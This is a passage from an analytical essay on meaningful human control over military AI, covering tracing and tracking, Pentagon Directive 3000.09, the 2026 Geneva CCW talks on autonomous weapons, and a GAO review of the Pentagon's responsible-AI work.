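Tracking also raises the question of whose reasons count. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later distinguished an operator's immediate intentions from the more general aims of designers and society. The plan for the province might fully reflect the general's wish for a quick river crossing but not the cabinet's wish to keep the neighbour out of the war. That plan would fail, because the cabinet sets the aims and its reasons matter most.

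Whether the plan satisfies tracing depends on what the general knew. Suppose he read only a summary and didn't know that the program ranks plans by how quickly they finish, while an engineer at the supplier knew about the ranking but had never heard of the harbour. Investigators could identify both people, but tracing would fail because neither understood what the program was likely to do to the neighbour. Tracing would succeed if the general had compared two alternatives, learned what the ranking left out and accepted the closure of the harbour for reasons he could state.

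The general wouldn't need to know how the program works internally, which even its developers understand only partly. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, calls for users to have a "functional understanding" of a weapon, and a similar understanding of the program would be enough here. The general should know what the program optimises, what information it lacks and in what situations it has failed.

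On this account, meaningful human control doesn't require a person to approve every action. A ship's gun that fires automatically within limits its crew understands may be under such control. Even four signatures may not be enough to put a campaign plan under it. The same conditions apply when people write the plan, so a general who signs his officers' plan without reading it doesn't meet them either.

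The tracing condition is too weak for strategic decisions, though, because it is met if one person somewhere in the chain understands the system, and that person could be the engineer. An engineer who understood every consequence of closing the harbour would still have no right to close it. The person who understands the plan must also have command authority.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

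The Pentagon refers to "human judgment" rather than "meaningful human control". Its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2018 the United States told other governments that the appropriate level could vary with the weapon, the type of fighting and even the function within one weapon. It also explained that a person has to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but doesn't have to control it manually.

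The directive requires developers to test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before forces receive them, though the deputy secretary can waive this review in an urgent case. Anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon must act with appropriate care and within the law of war.

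But the directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. Suppose a commander sends 50 drones into an empty valley for two hours to destroy any enemy radar they find. Under the American standard, the commander's choice of place, time and target type could be enough judgement. Under Article 36's original wording, whether that choice is enough depends on whether the mission counts as one attack or each of the 50 possible strikes counts separately.

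The two standards may require much the same work. In October 2026 Owen Daniels, an analyst at CSET, used both phrases for the same thing and described the American one as the Pentagon's term. He told Military Times that both require a robust understanding of a system's limits, which comes from development, testing and training (*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). But the directive wouldn't help the general with his campaign plan, because it doesn't apply to software that only gives advice.

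### What the Geneva experts agreed in 2026

Governments discuss these standards in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. The members held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

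In 2023 members told the GGE on LAWS to write "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text*, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This combined the Americans' term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control", without specifying how much of either was needed. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by a women's peace organisation that follows the talks, the chair had asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, before a weapon selects its own target.

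The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Delegates discussed it the following week, in a session recorded in a machine transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that the text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise them directly or indirectly. The answer to the chair's earlier question is therefore yes, and a commander's choices before the 50 drones take off could count as control.

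Several governments regretted cuts to the text. Brazil's delegate said that negotiators had removed references to reliability, predictability and traceability, and that the text no longer clearly recognised the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Panama was disappointed to lose some of the practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. Austria said that a few delegations had demanded many of the changes at the last minute.

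Participants had already complained in January 2026 that some of the agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) shows that a July draft contained all three terms. The ICRC called the testing and reliability requirements essential to making human control meaningful.

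The deletions matter because most definitions of meaningful control depend on these properties. A commander can't judge the likely effects of an unpredictable weapon, and investigators can't identify who is responsible without some record of what the weapon did. However, the chair said that the remaining safety measures are still based on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

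Governments also disagree about how much they agreed to. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said shortly before the adoption that it understood the references to control and human judgement as neither creating a new legal standard nor requiring constant direct control. In Turkey's view, a weapon may also perform functions on its own within limits that a person authorised beforehand.

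### The arguments over a binding treaty

Governments that want a treaty argue that voluntary standards will diverge. Austria told the September meeting that many national interpretations would undermine international law, and that another round of discussion wouldn't settle the remaining questions. New Zealand wanted common obligations and a combination of bans and rules. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked for a mandate to negotiate a treaty within one year.

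The ICRC accepts that some autonomous weapons can be lawful. It wants to ban those that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon wouldn't risk killing civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. To explain this limit, it gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a day. The bus is a lawful target that day, but a weapon that still classifies it as military the next morning may kill ordinary passengers.

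Russia's delegate said in September that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI, that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that such weapons could reduce the harm of war. Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to choose the forms and methods. Existing law does apply, but if each state chooses its own form of control, other states have no common standard by which to call that control inadequate, which is the outcome Austria fears.

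The United States praised the experts' text, especially its paragraphs on control and human judgement, and asked for more time. Its delegate wanted further work on how existing law applies and on when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. The delegate proposed a mandate of several years, more meetings, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The questions are real, even if the proposal could look like a way to postpone a treaty indefinitely. France, which was willing to negotiate, also listed reviews of modified systems among the unfinished work.

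Israel argued in earlier rounds of the talks that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that autonomous weapons might sometimes comply with it better than soldiers do. Both may be true of a particular weapon. A missile that can recognise an ambulance and turn away is better than one that can't. But this argument supports testing each weapon rather than leaving all of them without specific rules.

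Other governments worry that a treaty would hinder research or have little effect. India opposed stigmatising new technologies and wanted rules that leave room for legitimate research. Singapore said that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. Supporters of a treaty often cite the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, which reduced their use although the United States, Russia and China never joined. But several European countries near Russia have recently left that treaty, which suggests that a treaty without the major powers may weaken when its members feel threatened.

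### The Seventh Review Conference

Members had to decide what to do with the experts' text at their five-yearly review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports Stop Killer Robots' count of 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. Fewer states were ready to start from the existing text. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70, including 66 of the convention's 128 members. The rules require all members to agree.

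Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and its procedural objections led to several formal meetings being cancelled. Negotiators finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Members instead gave the experts two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel as the main opponents of binding commitments.

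The experts will also recommend what legal status the instrument should have, and a binding protocol remains possible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", according to Anews, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The new mandate goes further than the old one because the experts must now write an instrument, not just its elements. But any member can still prevent agreement in 2028, and the governments that opposed a binding text have given no sign of changing their minds.

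Supporters could pursue negotiations outside the convention. In October, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The vote took place in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. But some governments that want stronger rules are reluctant to leave the convention. South Africa, which supports negotiations, warned in September that moving them outside would deepen divisions. A separate treaty could be stricter, but it would probably begin without the countries that build most of these weapons.

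### Why advice on strategy falls outside the talks

Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would not restrict a general's campaign plan. On 4 September the chair explained that whether the experts' text covers a weapon depends on what the system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The text covers a weapon if staff give it a category of targets, such as enemy radars, and it determines which ones to attack. It apparently does not cover a weapon that staff send against a particular enemy formation they have chosen themselves.

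A program that writes a campaign plan can't attack anything, so it doesn't meet this description. Even if it recommended starting the war, left a ceasefire off the list of options and ranked the targets for the first day, the text wouldn't apply as long as people gave the orders. If the program could also launch drones, the text would cover it because of that ability. The negotiators set this limit because they began with weapons and needed a description that 128 governments could accept.

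Broader documents do cover advice. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, covers decision support as well as weapons. Under the declaration, governments should have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems for clearly defined purposes and train personnel to understand the systems' limits. The training should help users make judgements suited to the context and reduce automation bias. A general trained to that standard would be much more likely to notice that his program rewards speed above everything else.

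The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, in The Hague in 2023, produced a call to action that recognised that AI can shape decisions and asked that people remain responsible for them. The second, in Seoul in 2024, added a blueprint that called for appropriate human involvement in the development and use of military AI. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

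In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout a system's life. The resolution covers military AI in general, so it includes planning software, but it gives no test for whether a commander has really judged a plan.

| Text | Does it cover advice to a commander? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva experts' text, September 2026 | No, unless the system can also attack | No |
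| Directive 3000.09 | No | Yes, within the Pentagon |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes | No |
| REAIM documents | Yes | No |
| Resolution 79/239 | Yes, as part of military AI in general | No |

A binding treaty on AI advice would be difficult to write because almost any software that helps an officer decide could count, from a language model to a spreadsheet of fuel stocks. It would also be difficult to enforce. Inspectors can examine a drone, but no government will show them what its president asked a program before a war. National rules are more realistic. A defence ministry could require a record of the options a program rejected, and a parliamentary committee could examine the record in secret after the operation.

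### The AI-first policy and the Anthropic dispute

American policy in 2026 has favoured speed. In January a Pentagon memorandum announced that the department would become an "AI-first" fighting force. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a speech that month that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment" (quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). An imperfectly aligned system doesn't fully do what its users intend, so in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, Hegseth was willing to accept some failures of tracking in return for speed.

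This trade-off may well be a good one for a tool that sorts maintenance requests, because users will soon notice its mistakes and can correct them. It is worse for the plan to retake the province, because if the program has misunderstood the government's war aims, the error may become visible only after the neighbour has joined the war.

The January memorandum also required officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. This conflicted with Anthropic's two exclusions, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why he wouldn't drop them. He argued that AI-driven mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. He said current AI models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence.

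A more reliable model could remove Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons, but it would strengthen his objection to mass surveillance by making such surveillance easier.

The Pentagon replied that it had no plans to do either thing, and that a private company shouldn't decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. This argument has some force, because voters can remove the government but not Anthropic's management, and a commander needs to know that a supplier won't restrict a program during an operation. But a company may refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and the department could have bought from someone else, which would have been a much milder response than labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

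Strategic advice was not in dispute. Anthropic's two exclusions did not cover military planning, so under either side's terms a military staff could have asked Claude whether to extend a war. "Any lawful use" is also a weak limit on such advice, because the law leaves governments a wide choice of aims and methods. For example, closing the harbour in the general's plan might be lawful but still a terrible mistake.

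### The October 2026 review of ten projects

A review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives some idea of how the Pentagon applies its own standards. The office surveyed ten officials about ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects and published the results on 14 October 2026. The projects included tools to identify targets, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions. The auditors compared them with six tenets for responsible AI from a 2021 Pentagon memo. The tenets stress oversight, verification and monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the memo isn't a formal instruction.

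Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which may be a good sign, because it means they had looked for them. Ten projects can't represent 300, some were at an early stage, and the officials were describing their own work. The survey also didn't test whether users could recognise bad advice.

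The review's findings on staffing are more reliable, because they don't depend on how officials judge their own projects. In February 2026 only three of the ten posts in the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division were filled, or about one person for every hundred projects. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. The department's working council on the subject didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Four parts of the department told the auditors that during this gap they had run into problems that cooperation could have eased.

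The auditors recommended giving the council a charter and addressing the division's staffing. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, they also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations, including one to decide who is responsible for its AI workforce. The Pentagon agreed with the two new recommendations but had implemented neither by 22 October. Officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was being reorganised. The division helps educate the rest of the department about responsible AI, so its vacancies also affect how well commanders learn when to distrust a program's plan.
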